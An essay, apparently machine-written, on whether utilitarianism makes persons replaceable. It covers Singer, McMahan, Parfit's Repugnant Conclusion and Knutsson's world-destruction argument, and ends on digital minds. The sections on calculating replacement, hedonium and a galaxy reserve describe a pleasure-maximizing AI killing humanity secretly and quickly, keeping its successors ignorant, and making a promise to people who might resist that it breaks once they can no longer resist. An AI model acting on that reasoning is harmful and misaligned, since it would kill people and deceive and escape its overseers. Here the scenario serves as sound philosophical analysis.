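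McMahan argues that the case of the two women does not extend to killing. Parfit distinguished choices that affect how many people ever exist from choices that do not. Each of the two women will have one child whatever she does, so her choice does not affect the number. Killing and replacing a being does affect it, because two beings will have lived if the killer goes ahead, but only one if the killer refrains.

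Parfit thought there was as much reason to cause someone to exist who will live to 80, instead of someone else who will live to 60, as to save a 60-year-old who will then live to 80. Each choice adds twenty years of life. Saving a 20-year-old who will then live to 80 and creating an additional person who will live to 60 each add sixty years, but McMahan finds it hard to believe that the reason to create the extra person is as strong as the reason to save the 20-year-old, and notes that Parfit never claimed it was. So the case of the two women is a problem for the prior existence view, but someone can agree that both acted wrongly and still deny that a new life makes up for a killing, even the killing of a pig.

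### Why persons were supposed to be different

Singer never wanted to extend the argument to ordinary adults. In 1979 he tentatively suggested applying the total view to sentient beings who are not self-conscious and the prior existence view to those who are. That would have protected persons directly, but he dropped the idea in the second edition of *Practical Ethics*, as Persson (1995) reports in *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable*. Singer now thought that preference utilitarianism, which counts satisfied preferences instead of pleasure, distinguished the two kinds of being sharply enough on its own.

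For Singer, whether a being is replaceable depends on whether it can have desires about its future. He asks us to imagine an animal that is conscious but has no idea of itself as existing over time. It falls asleep with no hopes for the next day and wakes with no awareness of having existed before. If someone killed a group of such animals in their sleep and created the same number of new ones, this would be no different, from the animals' perspective, from the original animals waking up. For them, he writes, "birth and death cancel each other out". A person, by contrast, goes to sleep wanting to finish a degree, have children or go on living. Death frustrates those wants, and the birth of someone else does not satisfy them.

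Several philosophers questioned the line between the two groups in an online discussion of Singer's chapter. Lori Gruen described a cow walking towards greener grass. Killing the cow painlessly on the way would frustrate her desire to reach it, even if she has no concept of death. Singer accepted the point. He said the ability to anticipate the future comes in degrees, and that painlessly killing an animal like Gruen's cow is wrong, though less seriously so than killing a being with a longer view of its own future.

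David Sztybel objected that a longer happy life can be in the interests of an animal that cannot think about the future, just as anaesthesia before surgery is in the interests of a dog that does not understand it. Singer replied that dogs do have desires about the future. He was not sure that animals without such desires have an interest in living longer in any sense that would not also give merely possible animals an interest in coming into existence. This reply is consistent, but it assumes that a being's interests depend on what it can want. On a hedonistic account, an animal loses pleasures by dying whether or not it could have looked forward to them.

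### Hart's objection and the moral ledger

In a review of the first edition, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that preference utilitarianism did not protect persons. Preference utilitarians maximize the satisfaction of preferences just as classical utilitarians maximize happiness, and they already accept that other people's preferences can outweigh someone's desire to live. Hart asked why new preferences, created to replace the old ones, could not outweigh it too.

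Singer replied that satisfying a preference someone already has is very different from creating a preference in order to satisfy it. We have a reason to give thirsty people water, but no reason to make people thirsty just because there is plenty of water. People do sometimes give themselves new desires, for instance by walking to work up an appetite for a good dinner, but they do so for the pleasure, which they already wanted.

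Singer therefore proposed treating each unsatisfied preference as a debit in a moral ledger. Satisfying the preference only cancels the debit. Suppose a woman's desires for her future come to 100 units, all of which she would satisfy if she lived. Killing her leaves a debit of 100. A replacement with the same desires would open another debit of 100 and then cancel it, so the ledger would still be 100 short, however many such replacements there were.

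The ledger also explains the common belief, puzzling to utilitarians, that it is wrong to create a child who will be miserable but not obligatory to create one who will be happy. The miserable child brings debits that nobody can cancel, while satisfying the happy child's desires only brings the balance back to zero. The ledger also explains why Parfit's two women act equally wrongly, if both have children with larger uncancelled debits than necessary.

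But nobody satisfies every desire. If a child will have 1,000 units of desire over a long and joyful life and satisfy 990 of them, that life counts on the ledger as a loss of 10. Singer himself points out that this would imply it would have been better if none of us had been born.

Explaining the ledger in the second edition, Singer wrote that the value of creating and satisfying a desire depends on whether "the experience as a whole" will be desirable. Persson remarks that this sounds like classical utilitarianism and is hard to reconcile with the ledger. In the example of the walk before dinner, if the pleasure of the meal makes the appetite worth having, then satisfying a new desire can do more than cancel a debit. But then a replacement's pleasures could count in favour of replacement too.

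McMahan thinks the ledger works for conditional desires but not for categorical ones, a distinction he takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Conditional desires matter only if the person is going to stay alive, as the desire for water often does. Categorical desires, such as the desire to write a book or see a daughter grow up, give people a reason to stay alive. Babies begin with no desires and develop categorical ones only as they mature. If developing and satisfying those desires merely took a person from zero into debt and back again, satisfying desires could never make anyone's life go well or make it worth living.

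McMahan adds, following Bertrand Russell, that wanting things one does not yet have is part of being happy, so an unsatisfied desire is more than a lack. If satisfying a new desire can be good for someone who already exists, he sees no reason to ignore that good when the person who will have the desire does not exist yet. If he is right, Hart's question is still unanswered.

Even if the ledger worked, it would stop only new preferences from outweighing a person's desire to live. R. G. Frey, another participant in the online discussion, asked what would happen if millions of existing people intensely wanted someone dead. Those preferences already exist, so the ledger gives no reason to ignore them. Zuolo (2016), in *What's the Point of Self-consciousness?*, likewise argues that Singer cannot rule out cases in which killing one self-conscious being is the only way to satisfy the stronger preferences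 of another.

Singer answered Frey that at the most basic level even a sadist's desires count. But victims suffer far more from torture than sadists do from going without it, so people have good reason to make torture a crime, to discourage such desires and to give them no weight in everyday decisions. This is a good case for laws against torture, but it still depends on the victims having more at stake than the sadists.

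### Two kinds of value and McMahan's dilemma

In the third edition of *Practical Ethics* (2011), Singer adds another kind of value to avoid the conclusion that it would be better if nobody had been born. He compares a universe with no sentient life to a Peopled Universe, where several billion self-aware beings enjoy love, friendship, meaningful work and art as good as Shakespeare's and Mozart's. They eventually die, and some of their desires go unsatisfied. If unsatisfied desires count as negative and satisfying them only cancels that negative value, the empty universe is better. Singer finds it obvious that the Peopled Universe is better, and concludes that some things have value whether or not they satisfy anyone's preferences. He leaves open whether these include only pleasure or also love, knowledge and beauty. He thinks a universe of happy sheep would also be better than an empty one.

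This gives Singer two kinds of value, one that depends on preferences and one that does not. He admits that he has given up a great advantage of theories with a single value, whose defenders never have to explain how to weigh one value against another.

The philosopher Leslie Francis argued that unless the debits in Singer's ledger have absolute weight, enough good elsewhere can outweigh them. Singer agreed. He said the ledger shows only that creating a new being with an equally good life does not make up for killing a being with desires about its future. He added that it leaves open whether killing a being could be justifiable "because it will be replaced by a being with a much better life".

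This is a large concession, and it comes from adding the second kind of value. If only the ledger counts, a replacement's life can never contribute more than zero, however good it is. A much better life can therefore justify the killing only through value that does not depend on preferences, such as pleasure. The more of that value the replacement's life contains, the stronger the case for the killing.

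McMahan turns this into a dilemma. Suppose the two kinds of value can be traded off. Say, for illustration, that frustrating one person's desire to live counts for −1,000, and that a new person's life contains 50 units of pleasure and other such goods after subtracting any debits it leaves. Killing one person to create twenty others then breaks even, and creating twenty-one is an improvement. If the desire to live counts for −1,000,000 instead, it takes 20,001 new people to make the killing an improvement. Raising the weight raises the number of replacements required, but persons are still replaceable.

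The alternative is to give preferences what philosophers call lexical priority, so that no quantity of other value can outweigh even one frustrated desire. On this view, no number of happy newcomers can justify killing a person who wants to live. But every child will also have some frustrated desires, and no quantity of joy in the child's life can outweigh them, so it is always wrong to have children, a view called antinatalism. A utilitarian who keeps the ledger must therefore accept either that persons are replaceable or that nobody should have children.

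McMahan also finds a conflict between Singer's two kinds of value and his use of the two women. Suppose we can either give an existing person a benefit they want or cause a better-off child to exist instead of another child, and the gain is the same size in both cases. Parfit thought the reasons for each were equally strong. On Singer's later theory, the reason to help the existing person is stronger because it involves a preference. Singer therefore cannot both accept Parfit's judgement and keep his explanation of why persons are special.

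McMahan suggests that a utilitarian could avoid the problem by dropping the ledger and treating the satisfaction of a preference as a positive good. Only the preferences of people who exist whatever we choose would get special weight. The happiness and misery of everyone else would still count, but for less. This view does not imply antinatalism, and it explains why creating a miserable child is wrong. But it still permits killing a person who wants to live if enough well-off individuals, or even enough well-off animals, will exist as a result.

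Combining this theory with lexical priority would rule out killing for the sake of replacements, and without the ledger it would not make having children wrong. But any existing person's mildest wish would then outweigh the misery of any number of people whose existence is still undecided. A couple with a slight preference for conceiving this month could go ahead even if they knew that the child would live in agony, as long as nobody else minded.

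### Hedonism and the reasons that remain

Singer has since given up preference utilitarianism. In *Twenty Questions*, a published interview, he says that he already had doubts about it when he and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek began writing *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), and that her criticisms finally persuaded him to become a hedonist. He also says that he leans towards the total view. Together, these views aim to maximize total pleasure, and they remove the protection that persons were supposed to get from wanting to live. In *Peter Singer's Animal Ethics*, Allegri (2025) instead describes Singer as moving back and forth between preferences and pleasure before arriving at a theory with several values. That description fits the third edition of *Practical Ethics* better than the interview.

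This leaves only indirect reasons against killing, which concern its effects on people other than the victim. In the interview, Singer says that self-awareness no longer matters directly but may matter indirectly, because beings who know that others like them are being killed will fear the same for themselves. In a passage that Zuolo quotes, de Lazari-Radek and Singer write that killing a human is likely to cause more unhappiness among those close to the victim than killing an animal would, and more anxiety among others who fear that they will be next. Bentham said much the same in 1789. Delon concludes that persons are replaceable under Singer's hedonism, although the richness of their lives and the many side effects of killing them make them harder to replace than other animals.

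Grief and fear are strong reasons against killing in ordinary life, where murders rarely stay secret and most people have someone who would miss them. They are much weaker in Nozick's case, because secretly killing a hermit would leave nobody afraid or grieving. Zuolo argues that Singer cannot rule out secret killing on either of his theories. Singer and de Lazari-Radek have defended what they call esoteric morality, the view that an act can be right if done in secret even though it would be wrong to recommend it openly. Utilitarians can say people should follow a strict public rule against killing, but Zuolo thinks Singer has not shown that secret exceptions would be rare.

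McMahan doubts that the move to hedonism made much difference. If Hart was right, persons were replaceable on Singer's old theory too. Replaceability depends on whether a utilitarian holds the total view or the prior existence view, and hedonists can hold either. A hedonist who holds the prior existence view can reject replacement even for sheep, but has no reason to avoid creating a being whose whole life will be agony, apart from the effects on others. McMahan thinks this implication is enough to rule the theory out.

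### Regretting a justified replacement

Replacement disturbs people partly because it seems to involve thinking of the victim as a disposable object. Chappell (2015), in *Value Receptacles*, argues that utilitarians do not have to think of people this way.

Most people would not be glad if someone died in the prime of life and a marginally happier substitute took their place. Chappell says that utilitarians can agree if they count the interruption of a person's plans and projects as bad in itself, in addition to the loss of future happiness. This harm could outweigh the slight gain from the substitute, but not a very large gain. A strict hedonist also cannot use this argument, or Chappell's argument about finished projects.

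Utilitarians can relieve suffering for different reasons. If Bob is in agony, one utilitarian might help him to reduce the amount of pain in the universe, and would be just as satisfied if the same amount of pain vanished anywhere else. Another might help because the pain is bad for Bob. Chappell calls it perverse to care only about the pain, and says that utilitarians can and should hold that pleasure is good because it is good for the person who feels it.

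Someone can care about people's interests and still treat the people as interchangeable. Chappell imagines Connie, who has enough antidote to save one of two poisoned people. Total welfare will be the same whichever she saves, so she feels indifferent, as if choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Her only desire is for the greatest total, and both people are merely ways to satisfy it. She ought to feel torn, because each person's welfare is a separate end, even though the two are equally important.

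Seth Lazar objected that this describes a straw man. In a passage that Chappell (2018) quotes in *Constitutive Instrumentality*, Lazar argues that total well-being just is everyone's well-being taken together, so nobody could value the total for its own sake and the individuals only as a means to it. But *Value Receptacles* contains an example of this attitude. Someone offered a massage for either foot, when both would feel equally good, does not feel torn and has nothing to regret about the foot left unmassaged, because they want pleasant sensations in general. Someone could think about people in the same way, whether or not many utilitarians do.

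Chappell recommends a theory on which a benefit to one person can outweigh a harm to another but does not cancel it. Someone who spends $5 to make $10 has nothing to regret, but someone who harms one person to help another much more should regret the harm for the sake of the person who suffered it, even if causing it was right. Chappell later restated the idea in *Separate people have independent value*, arguing that someone who fully respects each person separately will regard the torture and death of five people as five times as bad as the torture and death of one.

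In replacement cases, this changes how the killer feels but not necessarily what the killer does. A utilitarian of Chappell's kind who kills Ann so that a happier Beth can exist will regret it for Ann's sake. If the same utilitarian spares Ann, Beth never exists, so there is no one for whose sake to regret the choice. Chappell accepts that we cannot want merely possible people to exist for their own sakes, but suggests that we can want it "for the sake of the world". On Chappell's view, respecting people separately does not require counting Ann's life for more than Beth's. Chappell leaves open whether there are other grounds for helping actual people before creating happier new ones. Unless a utilitarian finds such grounds, Ann has no extra protection against being replaced.

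### Interests, constraints and large numbers

McMahan accepts a limited form of replaceability but explains it differently. On his account, the strength of a being's present interest in a future good depends on how good it will be and how closely the being's present mind is connected to its later one. Memories, plans, beliefs and character strongly connect an adult's present and later minds, while a late fetus has hardly any connection beyond the same continuing consciousness.

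McMahan uses a case from Williams to show that this bare continuity still matters. In the case, someone will spend the next hour erasing all your memories, beliefs, desires and character traits while your brain stays conscious, and will then torture your body. It seems rational to dread the torture, even though little of your mind will be left to undergo it. So a fetus or newborn has a very weak interest in its future. This gives it slightly more protection than it has on Singer's view, where the loss of its future pleasure is bad only for the world.

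A being's weak interest in continuing to live can be outweighed by the better life its replacement would have. Many people think that if a fetus has an incurable condition that would make the child's life short and of low quality, the woman has a moral reason to end the pregnancy and conceive again. McMahan points out that anyone who agrees already thinks that some human beings are replaceable. If they think so even late in pregnancy, they should think the same of a premature baby who is younger and less developed than the fetus. Readers who find that conclusion unacceptable can instead reject the judgement about late abortion.

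Persons have a much stronger interest in living, and McMahan thinks that satisfying an existing interest matters much more than producing the same benefit by creating someone. One happier newcomer will therefore almost never justify killing a person. But the difference is finite, so enough newcomers would. Suppose that a year of good life for an existing person counts a hundred times as much as a year in a life we create. Killing someone with forty good years left is then as bad as losing 4,000 good years from created lives. Fifty new people who each live eighty good years would make up for that loss, and fifty-one would justify the killing.

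This is one of McMahan's reasons for rejecting every form of utilitarianism. He thinks the best protection for persons is a moral constraint, of the same kind as Nozick's side constraints, against harming or killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to it. He thinks these constraints are stronger the higher a being's moral status, which depends on its psychological capacities. They may not protect a fetus from being killed at all, and they protect an animal without self-consciousness less than they protect a person.

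McMahan does not think any constraint is absolute. In his view, replacing a person could be permissible in principle in extreme conditions, but it is enough if doing so is never permissible in practice. How much this protects people depends on how many better-off replacements a single killing could make possible and how much better off they would be.

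## From replacing one person to replacing everyone

In McMahan's example, fifty-one happy newcomers outweigh one existing person. Parfit had already argued in 1984 that, on the total view, enough people can outweigh any other population, even if their own lives are barely worth living.

### A monster made of numbers

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares a series of possible populations. Everyone in A has a very good life. B has twice as many people, each more than half as well off as the people in A, so B contains more happiness in total. C differs from B in the same way, and the series continues to Z, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. In his later essay, Parfit imagines that the people in Z never suffer but have only "muzak and potatoes". Z still contains the most happiness, just as a vast heap of bottles with one drop of milk in each might contain the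 most milk.

The total view implies what Parfit calls the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Ten billion people with 100 units of wellbeing each have a trillion units in total, so slightly more than a trillion people with one unit each have a higher total. If lives in the larger population are worth only a hundredth of a unit, it needs slightly more than a hundred trillion people.

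Parfit calls Z "another Utility Monster". It can outweigh everyone else even though it contains no remarkable beings, and it is easier to imagine than Nozick's monster. Parfit calls a case deeply impossible if it would require a major change in the laws of nature, including human nature, and he thinks Nozick's monster is deeply impossible. Z is only technically impossible, because it would require only different facts about resources. Parfit was less critical of Nozick's example in 1984 than in the later essay. He allowed that even a deeply impossible case can partly test a principle, and suggested that people faced with such a god-like being might begin to doubt their right to equality with it.

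Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion and try to explain why it seems wrong. One explanation is that people cannot grasp very large numbers, so they fail to see how much value billions of modest lives could add up to. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) agrees that people make such mistakes, for instance when they underestimate what natural selection can do in millions of years, but he denies that this is why most people reject Z. *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the repugnant conclusion* argues instead that in some instances the conclusion does not seem repugnant, so the conclusion as such cannot be at fault.

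Someone can accept that Z is better than A without accepting that anyone may be killed to bring Z about. Parfit compares whole populations, and points out that we could imagine a history in which only outcomes like Z occur, so that nobody is worse off than anyone else who ever lives. But if A's people already exist and hold the resources needed to create Z, someone would have to take those resources from them.

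In practice, the greatest total would not come from lives like those in Z, because, as Parfit notes, it takes many resources to make a life worth living. Suppose each person needs c units to reach this neutral point, and someone with r units gets √(r − c) units of pleasure. If R units are available, they support R/r people, whose total pleasure is R√(r − c)/r. The total is greatest when r = 2c, so everyone should have twice the resources needed for a neutral life. Now suppose someone designs beings that need only a hundredth as many resources to reach the neutral point. The population with the greatest total is then a hundred times as large, each member has a tenth of the pleasure, and the total is ten times as great. If c falls to zero, the total keeps growing as the population gets larger and each member gets less, which is Parfit's Z. Z is therefore out of reach partly because humans need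 so many resources to stay alive, and minds that needed fewer would bring it closer.

Parfit also quotes a writer named Mackay, who compared sentient beings to boilers. Engineers choose the boilers that convert energy most efficiently, and Mackay thought justice required choosing the beings that most efficiently convert resources into happiness. He was asking which beings should exist, while Edgeworth had asked how to share resources among those that already do. On the total view, if new beings would convert resources into happiness more efficiently, that is a reason to replace the existing ones.

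### Two ways to favour the end of the world

In 1984, the philosopher Dale Jamieson described an argument that a utilitarian cannot object to painlessly killing everyone now alive if equally happy people who would not otherwise have lived replace them. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) quotes this passage and remarks that philosophers have barely mentioned the argument since. Over the same period, they have often repeated a similar argument against negative utilitarianism, which counts only suffering.

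The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised that argument against his own view in 1955, and R. N. Smart published an English version in 1958. Its conclusion, as in Parfit's example, is that painlessly ending all life would be best, even in a paradise where one person was going to have one brief, mild pain. Many critics conclude that people drawn to utilitarianism should prefer the classical kind, which also counts happiness.

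Knutsson replies that classical utilitarianism has the same problem. In his Suboptimal Earth case, someone can slightly increase the future sum of well-being by killing everyone on Earth and replacing them with genetically modified organisms, brains in vats or sentient machines. In Suboptimal Paradise, the victims live in a paradise without suffering, and their replacements would have slightly more well-being in total. Classical utilitarianism implies that the killing is right in both cases.

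Some invented figures for the future show how the two theories differ.

| Option | Pleasure | Suffering | Pleasure minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone alone | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| Kill everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill and replace everyone | 1,300 | 400 | 900 |

A classical utilitarian should kill and replace everyone, while a negative utilitarian should kill everyone without replacing them. The negative utilitarian should regard replacement as the worst option because it adds suffering. In the Suboptimal Paradise scenario, however, a negative utilitarian has no reason to kill anyone.

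Classical utilitarians may reply that their theory favours killing everyone in fewer situations. Knutsson objects that there is no clear way to count possible situations. Classical utilitarians may also try to make the replacement sound attractive. The Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö has imagined a starry sky in which every point of light is a blissful robot, and thinks humans should step down in favour of wiser and happier successors. Knutsson observes that Tännsjö may have a peaceful, gradual change in mind. People who would willingly have no children for the sake of such successors might still object to being killed.

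Knutsson thinks the classical version is the more objectionable of the two, because killing to prevent something bad, as in euthanasia, self-defence or a police shooting, seems easier to justify than killing to create extra happiness. These examples support him less than they seem to, since euthanasia is supposed to benefit the person who dies, and the police may shoot attackers because of what the attackers are about to do. Neither reason applies to killing an entire happy population to prevent one pinprick. Knutsson also believes that positive well-being does not exist, and reports that even at the high points of his life he has felt relief but nothing he would call better than neutral. Anyone who shares this belief will see no benefit in creating happier successors, but most classical utilitarians will reject the belief.

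His more modest claim, that arguments about killing everyone give no reason to prefer classical to negative utilitarianism, is much stronger. Gustafsson (2022) rejects the negative theory in *Against negative utilitarianism*, but he concedes that many familiar objections to it have classical counterparts and so do little to decide between the two. He looks for an objection that has no such counterpart. In his main case, either everyone enjoys a century of bliss followed by a pinprick, or one person suffers a century of torture while everyone else feels nothing. With enough people, the pinpricks add up to more suffering than the torture, so a negative utilitarian who adds pains together must choose the torture. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* answers with a case in which a classical utilitarian must accept fifty years of torture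 for almost everyone, and a hundred years for one person, because the others also get fifty years of equally intense pleasure and one tiny extra pleasure. Both cases depend on adding small amounts across a huge population, as Parfit's Z does.

### Would it ever be the best thing to do?

Utilitarians can also say that killing everyone would never have the best results in real life, and Knutsson lists several reasons they could give. People with unusual aims usually achieve more by compromising with others than by fighting them. An attempt to kill everyone might fail and make the future worse. And some decision theorists think that an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will do. If so, an agent that wipes out others for its own values should expect more agents with different values to do the same.

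A negative utilitarian can give all the same reasons. Knutsson adds that the negative utilitarian's plan may be harder to carry out, because nuclear war would probably leave survivors and pathogens would be extremely difficult to use. He cites the view that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as humans across a wide range of tasks, is the only known technology highly likely to kill all humans. Such a system might spread through space and create vast numbers of sentient beings. A negative utilitarian would have reason to dread this, while a classical utilitarian might welcome it if the new beings were happy. Knutsson still thinks a careful, peaceful approach to AI is plausibly best on the classical theory too, since a mistake could prevent vast happiness or create vast suffering.

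Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, defended the practical reply in *How do most utilitarians feel about replacement thought experiments*, Richard Ngo's online discussion of Knutsson's paper. Shulman, who is not a utilitarian, argued that utilitarians should commit in advance not to carry out such replacements, because people who trust them will cooperate with them. Knutsson answered with a dictator who has never made such a commitment, doesn't need anyone's cooperation, and can now replace everyone. Shulman suggested that even this dictator might be living in a computer simulation designed to test how such rulers behave, or might one day meet aliens. But he granted that if the example excludes all such possibilities, the dictator would commit atrocities, and he concluded that everyone else has reason to keep such people out of power. That advice is sensible, but Shulman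 has conceded Knutsson's point about what the theory implies for the dictator.

Another possible reply is that utilitarians usually advise people to develop a firm disposition against killing. Knutsson accepts that this may be good advice for most people, but the killing would still be right by utilitarian standards whenever it had the best results. The best disposition may also differ between people. If vast amounts of well-being depend on a president's decisions, it might be best for the president to be willing to kill everyone in special circumstances.

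Another participant in the discussion observed that the best option would be to create the new beings and keep the existing ones too. This is correct whenever there is room for both. Replacement is better only when the existing beings use resources that would give the newcomers more pleasure.

### The calculation

An agent that aims only to maximize total pleasure must choose between an existing person and a successor, because there is room for only one. The person has 40 years left at 10 units of pleasure a year, or 400 units. The successor would have 40 years at 11 units a year, or 440. The change itself would reduce total pleasure by 30 units, leaving a net gain of 10, so the agent would replace the person. If the successor would have only 10.5 units a year, or 420 in total, replacement would mean a net loss of 10, and the agent would keep the existing person.

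Suppose that 20 of the 30 units lost are other people's grief and fear, the usual indirect reasons against killing, and that the other 10 go into making the successor. If the calculator replaces everyone at the same moment and without warning, nobody is left to grieve or has time to be afraid, so the loss falls to 10 units per person. The successor at 11 units a year now brings a net gain of 30, and the one at 10.5 brings a gain of 10. The calculator would therefore refuse to replace one person with this second successor but would replace all eight billion people together, although murdering everyone normally seems worse than murdering one person.

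People would be afraid if the replacement were announced, and if it were gradual they would also grieve for those already replaced. The indirect reasons therefore favour doing it secretly and quickly. The successors might also be afraid if they learned what had happened to the humans and expected even happier beings to replace them in turn. But the calculator could keep them ignorant or design them to be unable to feel fear.

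Some practical reasons against replacement remain. The most important is that the successors might not feel anything. Replacing everyone would then mean a loss of 410 units per person, 400 from lost human pleasure and 10 from making the successors. If conscious successors would have 440 units each, the calculator should go ahead only if it is more than 93% sure that they are conscious. It would be hard to be that sure about a new kind of mind. But if they would have 44,000 units each, a hundred times as many, the threshold falls to just under 1%. Uncertainty about consciousness is therefore a strong reason not to replace people with slightly happier successors, but a very weak reason not to replace them with enormously happier ones.

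Someone making this calculation could also be wrong about how good the existing lives are. Knutsson reports that two experts rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. One gave chickens raised for meat a 3, and the other gave them −8. If experts can disagree about whether an animal's life is worth living, an estimated difference between 10 and 11 is too uncertain to justify killing.

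Because killing is irreversible, such doubts are also a reason to wait. Suppose that a year's research would settle whether the successors are conscious, and that a successor could live only until the original 40 years were over. Waiting would lose one unit per person if the successors are conscious and save 410 if they are not, so it would be worthwhile even if the chance that they feel nothing were only one in 400. But this only postpones the replacement, because the calculator goes ahead once the research has shown that the successors are conscious.

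The risk of failure works in a similar way. A botched attempt would leave frightened and grieving survivors, and perhaps a war. If failure would lose 300 units per person and success would gain 30, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 91%. This should deter a weak system more than a powerful one, which is more likely to succeed.

### Hedonium

So far the successor has been a slightly happier person, but a calculator that can make any kind of mind probably has better options. *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), describes an AI with hedonism as its final goal. Such an AI would try to fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged in the best way to generate pleasure. It might first produce "computronium", matter arranged in the best way to compute, and use it to run digital minds in states of euphoria.

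Bostrom expects such an AI to leave out everything pleasure does not require. It might simulate only the reward circuitry of a mind, without memory, perception, language or the ability to plan. It might simulate that circuitry coarsely and replace repeated calculations with a table of stored answers. Several minds might also share most of their machinery.

The best successor may not be anything like a person, because a mind that only feels pleasure could need much less computing power. Suppose that running a human-like mind takes 100 units of computing power, of which four produce its pleasure and 96 support everything else. If all 100 units were used for pleasure, they could run 25 such centres of pleasure. Memory and language would be worth keeping only if they added more pleasure than the same computing power could produce elsewhere. People value friendship, curiosity and achievement partly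 for the joy they bring, but these would be an inefficient way to produce joy if the AI could produce it directly. Other machines that feel nothing could maintain the computers.

Hedonium can combine the intense pleasure of Nozick's monster with the enormous number of minds in Parfit's Z. The pleasure must be real, but nobody needs to have a life in the ordinary sense. A mind that relives its best second forever, with no memory of the previous second, would do as well as one that never repeats an experience.

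Bostrom thinks it is unclear how desirable this would be, even if the AI is right about what produces pleasure. If it is wrong, its shortcuts might remove something essential. The universe would then fill with unconscious computations, which he compares to endless copies of a smiley-face sticker. The search for efficiency makes this mistake more likely. The strongest evidence that a mind feels pleasure is its resemblance to a human or animal brain, and each shortcut saves resources by reducing that resemblance. An AI looking for whatever meets its definition of pleasure using the fewest resources is also likely to find any case in which the definition is wrong.

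### A galaxy for humans

The AI would not need an instruction to maximize pleasure. Bostrom also considers building an AI to do whatever is morally right, and a milder version that would follow humanity's considered wishes as long as it did nothing morally impermissible. If hedonistic utilitarianism is the true moral theory, the milder version makes little difference, because the theory permits only the act with the best results. The AI might then turn the accessible universe into hedonium. Running existing human brains is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so Bostrom thinks everyone would probably die.

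Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the AI turns almost everything into hedonium but leaves the Milky Way to humans and other animals, who could flourish there for billions of years. A hundred billion other galaxies would still be available for pleasure, so only a tiny fraction of the total would be lost. Bostrom is inclined to prefer this option. He admits that anyone who prefers it does not always put acting permissibly first, but he thinks the preference is consistent with giving morality great weight.

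Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, disagrees. The choice affects only what happens in the Milky Way, so he thinks the hedonium in other galaxies is irrelevant. For illustration, he supposes that the galaxy could support either 10²⁴ thriving beings or 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. By the standard Bostrom has assumed, choosing the smaller number would then be far more immoral than anything anyone has done on Earth. He suggests that excusing this choice because the loss is a small fraction of the total is like excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive. He nevertheless shares Bostrom's preference for keeping the galaxy, and says he does not know what he would do.

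On the total view, Haggstrom is right. By his figures, the reserve gives up 10²¹ happier beings for each one it protects, and the total view doesn't discount a pleasure because many others exist elsewhere. Reducing the reserve to one solar system would make the loss smaller, but it would still be a loss. Shulman thinks that refusing to leave existing beings even a solar system would be "ludicrously monomaniacal and overconfident", but he gives weight to moral views other than utilitarianism, which an AI with a total-pleasure objective would not do.

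Such an AI, or a person who shares its objective, could still have a practical reason to offer a reserve. Bostrom notes that it may be morally better to promote a less ambitious proposal if it has a better chance of success. The Milky Way is only about one galaxy in a hundred billion, so promising it to people who would otherwise resist is worthwhile if the promise raises the chance of getting the rest by more than about that fraction. Once nobody can resist, however, this reason disappears, and the AI will gain by taking the Milky Way as well unless something else binds it to keep its promise.

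## Digital minds as super-beneficiaries

Nozick only imagined his utility monster, and Parfit thought such a being was deeply impossible. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020; final version 2021), Shulman and Bostrom predict that people will eventually be able to build one. They claim that once technology is close to its limits, the same resources will produce vastly more well-being in digital minds than in biological humans. They don't assume that anyone will set out to maximize pleasure, and some of the pressures they describe are commercial.

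Shulman and Bostrom consider "utility monster" a potentially offensive name for beings that may just have great needs or wonderful lives, so they introduce two other terms. A super-beneficiary is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. For example, a machine would be a super-beneficiary if the money that cures one human headache could cure a thousand equally bad headaches in the machine. A super-patient has a higher moral status than a human, so its headache would matter more than an equally painful human one.

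The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks super-patients are possible because the mental capacities that give humans their moral status could exist to a superhuman degree. Others hold that humans already have full moral status, which nothing can exceed. The goal of maximizing total pleasure counts equal pleasures equally, whatever the status of the being that feels them, so it favors super-beneficiaries but gives super-patients no extra weight for their status.

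Shulman and Bostrom list nine paths to superhuman well-being. Some matter only on certain theories of well-being. Objective list theories, for example, hold that things such as knowledge and friendship are good for people, and not only because people enjoy or want them.

| Path | Theories of well-being it matters for | Shulman and Bostrom's own confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Any | High, since software is easy to copy |
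| Cost of living | Any | Likely |
| Subjective speed | Any on which a longer life or experience is better | Likely, given enough hardware |
| Hedonic skew | Hedonism, and lists that include pleasure | Some reason to expect it |
| Hedonic range | Hedonism, and lists that include pleasure | More speculative |
| Cheap preferences | Preference satisfaction | Conceptually simple |
| Preference strength | Preference satisfaction | Problematic |
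| Objective goods | Objective lists and flourishing | Good for many items, less clear for flourishing |
| Mind scale | Any | Quite plausible |

Six of these paths matter directly for maximizing total pleasure: reproduction, cost of living, speed, skew, range and scale. Shulman and Bostrom argue that so many paths make it more likely that at least one will work. That is true if the obstacles are separate engineering problems, but all six paths fail if digital minds feel nothing.

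### Copying and upkeep

Anyone with spare hardware can copy a program exactly. A copied mind is fully developed immediately, whereas a human pregnancy takes nine months and produces a baby. Manufacturers can keep building hardware as long as the minds running on it earn enough to pay for it, so a digital population could grow as much within part of a human lifetime as a human population does over centuries.

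Copying would also make replacement routine. When a better version of a mind came out, its owner could delete the old one and run the new one on the same hardware. The successor could be ready immediately, whereas the farmer in Singer's argument has to raise another pig. Shulman and Bostrom think economic pressure could make such replacement very frequent. They add that minds which could live for a long time but usually die young might have an especially strong claim to resources that would extend their lives.

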